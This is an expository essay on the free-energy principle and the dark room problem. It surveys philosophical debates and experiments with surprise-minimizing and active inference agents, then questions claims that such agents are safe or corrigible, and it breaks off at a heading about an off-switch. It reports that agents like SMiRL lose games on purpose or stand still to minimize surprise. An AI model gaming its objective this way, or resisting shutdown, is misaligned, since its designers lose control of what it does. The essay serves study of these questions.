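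Clark's denial is more moderate. In *Beyond Desire?* (2020), as Junker and colleagues report, he treats desires as "varying forms and time-scales of prediction" whose force depends on their precision. Identifying desires with a kind of prediction doesn't deny that they exist, just as identifying water with H₂O doesn't deny that water exists. To that extent, the accusation of smuggling in desires doesn't apply to him, because he includes them openly. But he holds that a single kind of state can serve as both belief and desire, so he still needs an account of precision that explains how a person can stop wanting something without changing their mind about the facts.

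Friston has sometimes defended a more radical position, a "desert landscape" in which there are no goals or rewards as such, only systems that appear to model and predict their surroundings. Junker and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow from the free-energy principle. If the principle means only that we can describe any lasting system as if it minimized free energy, it places no limits on the mechanism inside. A person could fit that description, as a rock could, and still have desires.

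*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) replies that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a series of inferences. The agent starts with a general inference about how its feelings are changing, which Krupnik calls "affective charge", and works down to inferences about how precise particular plans of action should be in the present context. This gives precision a source, which Clark's account needs. But if affective charge registers whether things are going well or badly for the agent, a critic can say that the feelings bring value into the account.

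Others accept that the models contain desires and see no problem with that. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) address the worry that the mathematics has no term for desire. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith and colleagues answer that some terms in the expected free energy formalism play the role of desires and have their characteristic direction of fit. On this view, "prior" is the mathematical name for what everyday psychology calls a "desire".

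McGregor and colleagues had already treated the matter as a practical one in 2015. They proposed the word "expectance" to cover both beliefs and desires, since "expect" can mean either "predict" or "intend", as in a parent's "I expect you home by ten". But in explaining their own agent, they used its current beliefs in the free-energy formula when the agent was working out where it was, and a desired distribution when it was choosing how to move. They acknowledged that the original mathematics doesn't make this distinction, but judged that keeping it is often convenient in machine learning and takes little computation.

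Accepting that preferred outcomes are desires makes almost no difference to someone building or fitting a model, since the formulas stay the same. It matters more to someone who hoped that avoiding surprise would explain why animals want anything at all. If C is a set of desires, the agent leaves the dark room because C gives darkness a low probability, but that doesn't explain why C contains the preferences it does.

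## Whether the free-energy principle can supply the preferences itself

Defenders of the free-energy principle would concede little by calling preferred outcomes desires if the principle could explain where those desires come from, since wanting a meal would then be one more result of avoiding surprise. Otherwise, an animal's reasons for leaving the dark room have some other source, and the principle only redescribes them.

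### Selection as free-energy minimization

In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton's character asks whether surprise reduction has to be part of a larger package of principles, and Friston's character answers that no other principles are needed. He argues that evolution also minimizes free energy, only much more slowly than perception and action do. On this account, natural selection selects the model with the lowest average free energy, and an animal's preferences are part of that model.

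Only the broadest version of the theory can use this argument. As Sims explains in *The Problems with Prediction*, a theory confined to the brain has to take the animal's body and niche as given, and then needs an account of how the brain's predictions come to reflect them.

For a fixed stream of observations, the statistics support Friston, because the model with the least average surprise is the one the observations support best. Friston's character then claims that each environment has a unique optimal agent. He says that a full specification of an environment is already a generative model, and that no other model can have lower free energy there.

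Animals can move, however, so their observations aren't fixed. An agent that expects darkness and stays in the dark room has less average surprise than one that expects the street and lives there, so selection for the lowest average surprise would favor it. Natural selection would probably remove it, though, because it would starve before it could reproduce. Friston's character can accommodate this, since he also says that agents exist for as long as they keep their free energy low. But starvation kills the agent whether or not its model makes hunger surprising, so selection here acts on survival, and low surprise is at most a sign of it.

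Clark's character also doesn't see how the principle could pick out the optimal animal in a wood that many animals share, each adapted to it in a different way. Friston's character replies that we could rank the animals by their average surprise if we could measure their sensations, because average surprise is the entropy of their sensory states over time. This answer is awkward because dark rooms lower entropy, and his solution to the dark room problem relied on distinguishing entropy from surprise under a model.

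The ranking would also favor creatures with poor senses. A creature with one one-bit sensor can't average more than 1 bit of surprise per observation, while an owl that distinguishes a thousand equally frequent sounds averages about 10. Friston could avoid this by comparing owls only with other owls, and his character does say that each creature has its own optimal actions and percepts. But the principle would then take as given what an owl is, including much of what owls want.

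### The niche and the time span

Thornton illustrates the same difficulty with four camera robots that all minimize surprise but react differently to the same image. Friston's character answers that evolution or a robot designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy.

The robots are meant to produce nicely angled video. MIN2, the robot that does nothing, would come out best judging by this one image, but it is useless for that job. A designer would therefore discard it, however low its free energy.

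This is why Clark's character asks what determines the job and the period over which to average. Friston's character replies that the theory determines the job, which is to minimize free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". He argues that the period doesn't need to be specified separately, because average free energy is lowest if free energy is lowest at every moment.

That holds only if an agent's actions now don't affect its surprise later. In the example of the room with five days of food, the trip to the shop raises surprise at first but prevents much more later, so an agent that always took the least surprising next step would stay in the room. Seth and colleagues' reply to the dark room problem depends on the agent accepting some surprise now to prevent more later, so it can't be combined with the claim that minimizing surprise from moment to moment is enough.

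Friston's character also answers that evolution gives agents priors that make the momentary choice a good one. That may be enough for a mouse avoiding birds, but it again makes the result depend on the priors, and Clark's character wanted an explanation of where those priors come from.

Clark's character sees two ways to read the claim that the free-energy principle "prescribes" the nature of living things. He accepts that free-energy minimization, alongside many accidents of history, has constrained the selection of everything about an agent. But he doubts that it explains everything about the agent as it now is, particularly in people, who grow up in surroundings that earlier generations designed. He treats how much it explains as an empirical question. Thornton's character objects that the principle depends on these other influences being in full working order but can't explain how they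 operate.

### Preferences as the states a system returns to

A later form of the theory avoids the contest between models. It starts from a system that tends toward certain characteristic states wherever it begins. In the long run, the probability of finding the system in each state settles into a fixed distribution, called a steady-state density. If one measures surprise against this distribution, the states the system keeps returning to are unsurprising by definition, and they can serve as its preferences.

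Body temperature gives a simple case. Suppose that

rate of change of T = −k(T − 37) + random disturbance

where k is a positive number that sets how strongly the body corrects itself. If the disturbances are rapid and follow a bell curve of fixed size, the temperature settles into a bell curve centered on 37 °C. The surprise of a temperature under that curve grows with the square of its distance from 37, so the slope of the surprise is proportional to T − 37. The first term of the equation therefore moves the temperature straight down the slope. One can say that the body corrects deviations from 37 or that it minimizes surprise, and the equation is the same.

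More complicated systems also have a second kind of motion, in which they circulate among equally surprising states. In 2022, Friston and colleagues showed how to divide the motion of any system with a steady state into these two parts, plus a correction term.

Preferences of this kind don't have to come from a designer or a separate theory of value. But they summarize what the system does, so they can't also explain why it does it. The 37 in the equation comes from shivering, sweating and the brain circuits that control them. For a corpse in a room at 20 °C, the equation would contain 20, and by the same definition the corpse would prefer 20. Friston and colleagues note that the mathematics up to this point applies equally to steady states of high and low entropy. They later restrict it to low-entropy states to describe the kind of self-organization found in living things.

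Defining an animal's preferences by its steady state fits both an animal that always leaves dark rooms, whose steady state mostly excludes them, and one that lives in a dark room, whose steady state is concentrated on darkness. To use the definition for prediction, someone would have to estimate the steady-state distribution from the animal's past and then check whether its later behavior matched.

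The states a thing tends to occupy also depend on the time span considered. Friston and colleagues require only that the distribution stay constant over the timescale on which the thing exists. Over an afternoon, a roosting bat keeps returning to darkness and stillness, but over a month it also returns to its hunting grounds. Over two centuries, the bat dies and its body settles into a different state.

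### Criticism of the steady-state argument

Friston also argues that the inside of such a system will appear to infer what is outside it. The argument requires a Markov blanket, a set of variables, such as the states of the senses and muscles, that separates the inside from the outside.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found two definitions of the Markov blanket in the literature. The first requires the inside and the outside to affect each other only through the boundary. The second requires them to be statistically independent once the state of the boundary is known. Biehl and colleagues constructed some systems that satisfy only the first definition and others that satisfy only the second.

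They also proved by counterexample that the original "free energy lemma" is wrong as stated. According to the lemma, one can always rewrite the motion of the internal and active variables as a descent on free energy, where the internal variables encode a belief about the outside. The lemma becomes true if the belief may also depend on the boundary variables, but only trivially, because one can then define the belief as whatever the correct inference would be. A later version of the argument adds a condition that, together with the first definition of the blanket, prevents the sensory variables from directly influencing the internal ones. This makes it doubtful that the sensory variables are sensory at all.

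Biehl and colleagues left open whether anyone could repair these faults. Their criticism applies to the claim that every lasting system already minimizes free energy. They exempted agents that do so by assumption, so it doesn't affect a program written to minimize free energy.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined newer versions of the argument in very simple systems with linear equations and weak connections. They found that the required conditions hold only in a very narrow range of cases, where perception and action are symmetrical in a way that would be highly unusual for a living thing.

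Aguilera and colleagues' second objection matters more for the dark room. The free-energy argument uses the average motion of a system, given the current state of its boundary, to predict how the system's expected state will change. But the average leaves out the system's history. An animal's skin might register 15 °C both when walking toward a warm burrow and when walking away from one. If the two are equally common, its average motion at that reading is zero, although the animal is always moving. In the systems they studied, they found that the direction in which free energy falls gives no information about the path a particular agent takes. They compare this with the claim that a population maximizes fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do.

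*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) defends the principle by treating the steady state as a stipulation, so the principle is about things that have reached one. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers another group of critics, Raja and colleagues, who argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket and therefore fall outside the principle. It accepts the logic but rejects the premise, because the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gains dimensions. It adds that a newer formulation allowing for turnover of material may cover cases such as a candle flame.

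*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports an explicit acknowledgment that the steady-state version applies only to objects that interact sparsely or weakly with their environment, and traces many of the criticisms to the literature's earlier focus on "static" blankets. Animals eat, breathe and move about, so this restriction excludes much of what the principle was meant to cover until a version with moving boundaries succeeds.

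Even a complete repair wouldn't supply the preferences, because if nearly every large system has a Markov blanket, having one can't explain why a mouse looks for seeds and a boulder doesn't.

### A framework rather than a hypothesis

Friston also has a more modest account of what the principle is for. At the end of the 2012 dialogue, his character compares it with the principle of least action, on the grounds that free energy averaged over time is what physicists call "action". To derive an animal's behavior, a theorist has to add a generative model that includes preferences, just as a physicist has to add masses and forces to derive a planet's orbit.

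This fits poorly with the earlier claim that the principle picks out a unique agent for each environment. The character also goes beyond the analogy and predicts plausible neural accounts of perception, planning, exploration and even self-awareness that rely only on free-energy minimization. He says he will look for a better model if they don't arrive within a few years. Accounts of planning and exploration have since appeared, but most use expected free energy. Whether they meet his condition depends on the disputed claim that expected free energy follows from the principle.

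Seth and colleagues also take the modest view, calling the principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis in and of itself". They cite the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who judged research programs by whether they kept leading to successful new predictions.

Sun and Firestone find this defense "a little too clever". They accept that a framework may not be falsifiable, and say the same of reinforcement in behaviorism. But they argue that one can falsify the thesis that reinforcement captures everything about us, and likewise the thesis that prediction error does. They also complain that both groups of defenders call predictive processing testable without saying what results should lower our confidence in it.

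Seth and colleagues can reasonably answer that the models of eye movements they cite could fail. But such a failure would count against a particular model, and a defender could keep the principle and try another. The modest view therefore protects the principle but gives up the principle's answer to the dark room problem. If the principle makes no predictions until someone adds a model, it doesn't predict that animals leave dark rooms.

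Klein, who reads the principle as an idealization, concludes in *What do predictive coders want?* that real systems can embody motivation in various ways consistent with it, some of which involve the body and its surroundings. Junker and colleagues similarly describe a "low road" to predictive processing, which starts from the idea that the brain makes inferences and adds whatever the data require. This approach can include desires without contradiction because it isn't meant to derive them from the conditions of existence.

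### Agents that learn their preferences

Thornton's character hoped that working models would eventually settle the debate. The most relevant ones start without preferences and acquire them from experience.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, put agents on a three-by-three grid representing a frozen lake. One square contained a Frisbee and another a hole, and an agent that reached either stayed there until the episode ended. In the usual version, the researchers specified preferences that made the Frisbee about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable as the hole, and the agent almost always reached the Frisbee. An agent with flat preferences that it couldn't change ended up in the hole about half the time, because finding either object reveals where the other is.

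In the learning version, the agent began with one imaginary observation of each type of outcome and added to the counts as it went along. Its preferences could differ from step to step. Suppose it is in the hole at the fourth step of five successive episodes, and each episode adds one to the count for that outcome. Its preferred probability of being in the hole at that step rises from 1/3 to 6/8, while the probabilities for the Frisbee and for plain ice fall to 1/8 each.

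Some agents learned in this way to seek the Frisbee, and others to seek the hole. When the researchers let an agent learn about both the lake and its own preferences, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. They count this as success because an active inference agent aims to maintain a consistent way of life, whatever the game's designer intended.

The hole is effectively a dark room. The agent fell in, couldn't get out, repeatedly observed itself there and came to prefer it. Critics feared this would happen to an agent whose expectations follow the evidence. The result also depends on the researchers' choices. They made the hole inescapable, which is why the agent observed it so often. They also chose the flat starting counts and the types of outcome an agent could come to prefer.

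Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, tried a similar method, called Pepper, in larger worlds. They trained a neural network to predict its surroundings, then froze it and let only the preferences change over 50 episodes. One version learned to prefer hidden states and the other reward signals, which these agents treated like any other observation. The researchers also varied how often the map changed. They measured exploration by how much an agent's routes differed between episodes.

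On a 16-by-16 frozen-lake map that never changed, agents that learned preferences over states confined themselves to a small area and grew more confident that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored the most and took long routes. When it changed at every step, they again stopped exploring. These agents had learned to prefer two locations and went directly to one of them, no matter how the map changed.

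The other test used a small three-dimensional room with colored floor tiles and grey walls. Both versions came to strongly prefer looking at the walls, even though the floor kept changing. An agent that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers give three reasons: the preference for grey built up fast, the room offered few distinct states, and the network could predict it well.

These agents did much of what the original objection said a surprise minimizer would do, even though they used expected free energy, which rewards gaining information. Curiosity kept them moving only where the world kept changing, and not always then. Sajid and colleagues found that removing accumulated counts kept agents exploring, so an agent that learns its preferences need not end up facing a wall. They also recommend giving future agents a richer set of categories. But a designer still has to set how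 much an agent forgets and which categories it has.

They acknowledge that without a reward function, the designer loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They advise against using Pepper where people need control over the agent, as in a self-driving car, unless it learns precise preferences under supervision.

Another approach is to learn preferences from an expert who already has suitable ones, as Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) did in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024), a survey, describes this as learning from expert simulation. The method should avoid the preference for walls if the expert isn't interested in them. The preferences then come from an expert whom the designer has to choose.

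Most designers still write the preferences in by hand, and even a single goal leaves them choices. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) gave agents the task of crossing a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Some agents had a "hard" goal, which put nearly all the probability in their preferences on the final square. Others had a "soft" goal, which gave more probability to squares closer to the final one. Half of each group also had a separate preference for each step, marking out a route.

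All ten agents with hard goals and a marked route succeeded in every episode from the eighth onward. Agents with soft goals and a marked route took longer and sometimes failed. Agents without a marked route succeeded less reliably, but they learned more about the grid and eventually found all six shortest paths.

An agent with a preferred destination but no preferred route can favor an untried plan over one it knows will work. Suppose it gives the final square a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01, and scores four-step plans by risk alone. The plan it knows will work spends three steps on unwanted squares, at 6.64 bits each, and arrives on the fourth, for a total of about 20 bits. For a plan it has never tried, it may consider all nine squares equally likely at every step, which gives 2.75 bits a step, or 11 in total. The untried plan therefore has the lower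 risk. If the designer instead assigns 0.92 to the right square at each step, the known plan's total falls to about 0.5 bits. Torresan and colleagues observed this attraction to unfamiliar plans in their agents without a route. It didn't ruin the agents' performance, partly because they chose the action with the most support across all their plans rather than the first action of the best plan.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behavior doesn't follow from minimizing free energy alone, and that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function.

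### Machines without ancestors

An animal's preferences have a history, and a defender can argue that free-energy minimization describes it, but a newly built machine has no such history. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* makes this difference explicit. For an animal, a theorist treats the states it returns to as its preferences. When engineers use the principle to build a machine, they start from the preferences and write them into the generative model as priors, which define the steady state that the system will approach.

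Engineers could give a machine an evolutionary history by simulating one, and Friston's character mentions research in which robots' bodies and controllers evolve together. But the engineers would have to answer Clark's questions about the niche and the time span themselves, by deciding what the simulated world contains, what counts as dying and how long a generation lasts. If they breed from the agents with the lowest average surprise, the ones in the dark room will take over, whereas if they breed from those that have eaten, and the only food is in the street, the descendants will go outside.

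## What surprise-minimizing programs do in experiments

Engineers can study how a surprise minimizer behaves by rewarding a program for being in familiar states. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built such a program, called SMiRL, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". It has no preferred outcomes and is not rewarded for playing a game well.

SMiRL is close to the tally-keeping agent that, according to the objection, should settle in the dark room. It works in episodes, each of which starts with an empty record, and repeats three steps:

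1. It acts and observes the new state, s.
2. It receives the reward log p(s), where p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has seen so far in the episode. This is the surprise of s with the sign reversed.
3. It adds s to the record and refits p.

Over many episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more of this reward. The policy's inputs are the current state, the parameters of p, and the number of steps taken. It needs the last two because the same state can earn different rewards at different times. They also let the program plan changes to its own record, so it can enter an unfamiliar state that will become familiar if it stays.

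In Tetris, p contains a separate probability for each square of the board. Suppose a bottom square has been full 90% of the time and a top square 10%. A board with the bottom square full and the top one empty carries 0.30 bits of surprise from these two squares. If the top square also fills, their surprise rises to 3.47 bits. Minimizing surprise therefore favors keeping the top of the board clear, even though nobody gave the program the rule that a full board loses the game.

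Friston's distinction between entropy and surprise doesn't help this program leave a dark room, because its model simply follows the frequencies it meets.

### Environments that don't stay still

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL on Tetris, on two tasks in the shooting game Doom where monsters throw fireballs, and on a simulated humanoid robot. They placed the robot at the edge of a cliff, on a treadmill and on a pedestal where objects hit it. They compared SMiRL with two programs that seek novelty and with versions trained on each task's own reward. They trained each program six times in the games and twelve times with the humanoid, using a different random seed each time.

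After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played Tetris without losing, which matched the performance of the program trained to avoid losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs, brace itself at the cliff edge and stay on the pedestal. The programs that sought novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris, and their humanoids jumped off the cliff.

These results show that a program without preferences can learn complicated behavior. However, Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose "unstable" environments, which become disordered unless the agent acts to prevent it. In Tetris, for example, an agent can't minimize surprise by doing nothing, because the blocks keep falling. In a static environment, they say, SMiRL may trivially find a low-entropy policy.

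To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states each program visited with that of a program acting at random. The table gives the differences for some of their tasks and for three Atari games. A negative sum means that there is more disorder to remove than to add. (The density models differ, so only the signs are comparable between rows.)

| Environment | Surprise minimizer minus random | Novelty seeker minus random | Sum |
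|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, "Defend the Line" | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| Doom, "Take Cover" | −7.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| Assault (Atari) | −56.9 | 11.3 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

In Berzerk, minimizing surprise achieves little more than random play, while seeking novelty has a large effect. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

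The "haunted house" test bears on the claim that agents accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. Enemies chase the program through a set of rooms, and it can escape to a safe room through doors whose positions change every episode. The fully trained program accepts more surprise early on and has much less later. But SMiRL didn't explore enough to find the safe room by itself. It learned the route only when Berseth and colleagues added a separate reward for visiting new places. It also needed a novelty reward to develop a better walk on the treadmill. Exploring had a long-run benefit in both cases, but minimizing surprise wasn't enough for the program to discover it.

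### Losing on purpose

SMiRL sometimes avoided surprise by ending the game. In Doom it learned to finish episodes as soon as possible, because this returned it to a similar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to turn on "god mode", which keeps the player alive. In Tetris it could pile its pieces into one tower and lose quickly. To discourage this, the researchers made the board clear after a loss while the episode and its record of past states continued.

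If a program minimizes its total surprise, it does better by losing quickly. In Tetris, every board adds zero or more bits of surprise. A quick loss after 20 boards at 3 bits each adds up to 60 bits, while 500 boards of good play at 1 bit each add up to 500. The long game is better if the program minimizes average surprise per board. A defender can fairly say that the free-energy principle concerns averages over time in a system that continues to exist. But then something has to impose the requirement to continue existing, and in these experiments the programmers did so by removing death from the game.

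The humanoid results depended less on episodes ending early. When Berseth and colleagues fixed the episode length, so that a fall no longer cut an episode short, SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal. The treadmill was too difficult for the learning algorithm under those conditions.

### The maze and the butterflies

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested surprise minimization in two tasks. One is a maze with a single exit where nothing moves except the agent, the kind of still environment that the dark room objection describes. In the other, butterflies fly at random on an open grid, and the agent can catch them. The researchers trained one program on SMiRL's reward and another on the same reward with the sign reversed, which makes it seek surprising states.

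In the maze, the surprise minimizer learned to stand still, as the dark room objection predicts. Its surroundings never changed, so its surprise fell toward zero. In the other task, the same program caught butterflies, because each one it removed left fewer moving things on the map. The surprise maximizer explored the maze and reached the exit, but it avoided the butterflies because live ones keep producing new arrangements.

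The maze result doesn't refute the reply from evolved expectations, because SMiRL has no evolved expectations. It does confirm that the objection is right about an agent whose expectations come only from its own recent experience. The butterfly result adds to the thought experiment by showing that an agent in a changing environment may have to work hard to keep surprise low, and that its behavior can look like pursuing a goal.

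### The noisy television

Rewarding surprise has its own well-known failure, the "noisy-TV problem". A program rewarded for prediction errors can watch random static on a television forever, because the next picture is always unpredictable. In the earlier example of two streets, such a program would get 2 bits of surprise from every look at the street with four random sights. The street with a fixed but unknown sight would give it 2 bits once and nothing afterward, so it would choose the random street even though there is nothing to learn there.

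The novelty seeker gets stuck watching random events, which is almost the opposite of a surprise minimizer staying in a dark room because nothing happens there. Rewarding information gain avoids the novelty seeker's problem if the agent's model treats the static as noise.

Some programs approximate information gain by training several models on the same data and rewarding disagreement between their predictions. When the input is pure noise, the models gradually come to predict the same average, so the reward fades even though each model still makes large errors.

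### A program that chooses its own aim

Since each aim works in only some environments, Hugessen and colleagues built a third program that chooses before each episode whether to minimize or maximize surprise. It uses a "multi-armed bandit" algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favors the one that gives the best results. The algorithm also gives a bonus to an option it has tried less often, so that a few unlucky tries don't rule it out.

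The bandit needs a measure of success that doesn't use the score of the game. Hugessen and colleagues chose

feedback = | (H_agent − H_random) / H_random |

where H_agent is the entropy of the states the program visited in the episode and H_random is the entropy that random actions produce in the same environment. A large difference in either direction is evidence that the program controls its surroundings.

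For example, suppose random play gives an entropy of 50 bits. If minimizing surprise lowers the entropy to 40, the feedback is 0.2, and if maximizing surprise raises it to 55, the feedback is 0.1, so the bandit will come to favor minimizing.

In five training runs per setting, the adaptive program learned to maximize surprise in the maze and reach the exit. In Tetris, it learned to minimize surprise and survived to the end of the game. It also minimized surprise on a large 32-by-32 butterfly grid, where it caught more than half the butterflies.

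On a small 10-by-10 grid, the program settled on maximizing surprise. Random wandering already catches most of the butterflies there, so avoiding them changes the entropy about as much as catching them does. Hugessen and colleagues then varied the number of butterflies on the large grid. The program avoided the butterflies when the grid was crowded, caught nearly all of them when there were very few, and switched between the two behaviors at densities in between.

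Hugessen and colleagues conclude that the program earns high rewards in all of these demonstration tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the crowded grids. The task's designers count a caught butterfly as a success, but the feedback formula measures control, which a program can show either by catching butterflies or by letting them live.

Results in ready-made games were also mixed. In a simplified version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the adaptive program scored about as well as a program trained on the game's reward. It also did well in Breakout. But in simplified versions of Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, the program trained on reward ended up with about the same entropy as random play, so controlling entropy in those games has little to do with winning. In the original Atari version of Freeway, the pure surprise minimizer scored zero.

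### Curiosity in the same maze

PRIME, the curiosity-driven program from *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, was tested on the same two tasks in 2026, using 10-by-10 grids. It keeps one reward throughout and doesn't need a bandit. The reward is higher for situations the program has rarely encountered and lower for actions with unpredictable results. This is meant to make it explore while there is something to learn and then prefer predictable places. The table gives averages over 15 runs, except for the random walker, whose figures come from a calculation.

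| Program | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the maze exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation (a novelty seeker) | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task's reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL again failed in the maze. Its modest score with the butterflies is weaker evidence, because it had 250,000 steps of training, compared with 10 million in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments. An agent rewarded for disagreement caught fewer butterflies than one that wandered at random, so the remedy for noisy televisions didn't help much here. But random network distillation, an ordinary novelty-seeking method, did well at both tasks, so it is doubtful that an agent needs to combine the two aims to succeed at these tasks.

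The exit rates in the table are each program's best over 20 consecutive episodes. Late in training, every program without a task reward stopped going to the exit, and PRIME's rate fell to 0.04. One would expect this of an agent with flat preferences once the maze is no longer new. The program trained on the task's reward still reached the exit every time in 14 of its 15 runs. The paper proposes saving the program at its peak and then training it on a task, but someone has to know that the exit matters to recognize the peak.

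PRIME's success with butterflies is also partly due to how its designers counted situations. The program keeps a count for each combination of its position, its action and the number of butterflies left. Catching a butterfly therefore leads to a new set of combinations with low counts, which the paper identifies as the main source of novelty in the task. If the program had counted only combinations of position and action, a catch would have brought no such novelty bonus. The result is thus better evidence that PRIME seeks novelty than that surprise minimization emerges from curiosity.

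### Where recent active inference agents get their preferences

None of these programs has preferred outcomes the way a typical active inference agent does. Berseth and colleagues point out that many active inference programs encode the task's reward as a prior and then bring their states closer to it, whereas SMiRL starts with no prior data. Torresan and colleagues describe the same practice in more recent work, noting that researchers who test active inference agents in reinforcement learning environments commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent desires.

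*AXIOM* (2025), by a team from the company VERSES and several universities, describes one of the more capable agents of this type. AXIOM learns to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It divides each image into objects, works out how they move and what happens when they meet, and adds new categories when the old ones don't fit. It plans 32 steps ahead by simulating up to 512 sequences of actions and scoring each one. Leaving out a discount for later steps, the score is

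score = sum over steps of (predicted game reward + 0.1 × expected information gain)

The first term replaces preferred outcomes and comes from the game. The team created the ten games, with help from a language model, so the scoring rules are theirs too. The team also chose the value 0.1, which sets how much reward the agent will give up to learn something.

AXIOM played each game for only 10,000 steps, with ten runs per game. On average, it scored higher than two leading deep-learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, in six games, tied with the better of them in two, and came last in the other two, Cross and Drive. These are good results for so little experience, but they don't test whether avoiding surprise is enough, because the score AXIOM used to choose its actions always included the game reward.

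The team did test AXIOM without the information term, and its average score went up in eight of the ten games:

| Game | With information gain | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 |
| Aviate | −90 | −71 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the one in Cross is large. The paper's explanation is that curiosity leads the agent into situations that are informative but lose it points. Over a longer period, the knowledge might make up for the lost points. In these tests, though, the agent's performance came mostly from the reward, and the part of the score specific to active inference clearly helped only in Bounce.

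AXIOM's knowledge of objects is partly built in as well. Its model gives each object on the screen a 1% chance of disappearing at each frame, and no chance of coming back by itself once it has disappeared. The paper describes AXIOM's core priors as "engineered rather than discovered autonomously".

### What designers supply without writing preferences

SMiRL comes closest to an agent built only to avoid surprise, but its designers still made choices that affect what it does, including which features of the world count as its state. Hugessen and colleagues gave their programs a map showing every object, so a butterfly on the far side of the grid added to the agent's surprise. An agent that saw only its own position could stand still among the butterflies with no surprise. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is strong and suggest that designers could set tasks by choosing what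 an agent observes instead of writing a reward.

What an agent finds surprising also depends on the type of probability distribution it uses. SMiRL treats the 40 squares of its small Tetris board as independent. Suppose the board alternated between a checkerboard and its opposite. Each square would be full half the time, so every board would have a surprise of 40 bits. A distribution over whole boards would give each pattern a probability of one half, so the surprise would be only 1 bit. An agent with the first model would avoid this alternation, while an agent with the second might not. Hugessen and colleagues used one type of distribution for simple maps and another for Atari images.

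Episodes lasted 500 steps in SMiRL's games and between 100 and 500 in the maze and butterfly tasks. Episode length limits how far ahead it is useful for the program to plan, much like the planning horizon in the example of the room with five days of food. Berseth and colleagues regard minimizing surprise over a single long life, without resets, as an unsolved problem.

The environment has the largest effect on what these programs do, as the maze and butterfly experiments show. In Tetris, keeping order is the same as playing well, and it is easy to overlook that someone chose a game where this is true.

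Designers can also fill the record before the program starts. Berseth and colleagues gave SMiRL a Tetris board with a box pattern as its past experience, and it arranged its pieces to resemble the box. When given a checkerboard instead, it worked toward a checkerboard. In another test, they combined SMiRL's reward with a reward for walking and loaded the record with eight examples of walking, 256 steps each. The humanoid learned faster and fell less often than with an empty record. This is very close to how evolved expectations are supposed to work, since the agent acts to make its observations match a past it never lived through, although here the researchers chose that past.

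## What follows for claims that active inference agents are safe

Supporters of active inference often claim that it would make artificial agents safer. The company VERSES credits active inference agents with "explainability and intrinsic safety", and *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls the framework "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making".

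One reason given for thinking active inference agents are safe is that people can read their preferences. A standard program stores these in its C matrix, where a user can write them and an auditor can read them. Sajid, Ball and colleagues argued that this avoids the problem of badly specified reward functions, which can lead a program to do the wrong thing.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to consider active inference agents safe. It contrasts maximizing a single reward with "satisficing", which means meeting several constraints well enough. A satisficing agent has goals that it can fully meet.

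Supporters also expect such agents to be cautious. According to *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), the risk term in expected free energy steers an agent away from outcomes to which its preferences assign a low probability, and the agent's curiosity leads it to ask questions before it acts. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) adds that the drive to minimize surprise promotes corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction or shutdown.

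The dark room problem gives a reason to doubt that the framework itself provides this safety. Agents that followed the same rule stayed in the room or left it depending on their priors. If the prior alone determines that, it also determines whether the agent is harmless. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, a paper by supporters of the framework, any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies the framework's assumptions behaves exactly like some active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences. So if one of those reinforcement learning agents would do harm, some active inference agent would do the same harm.

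### An agent and its off-switch

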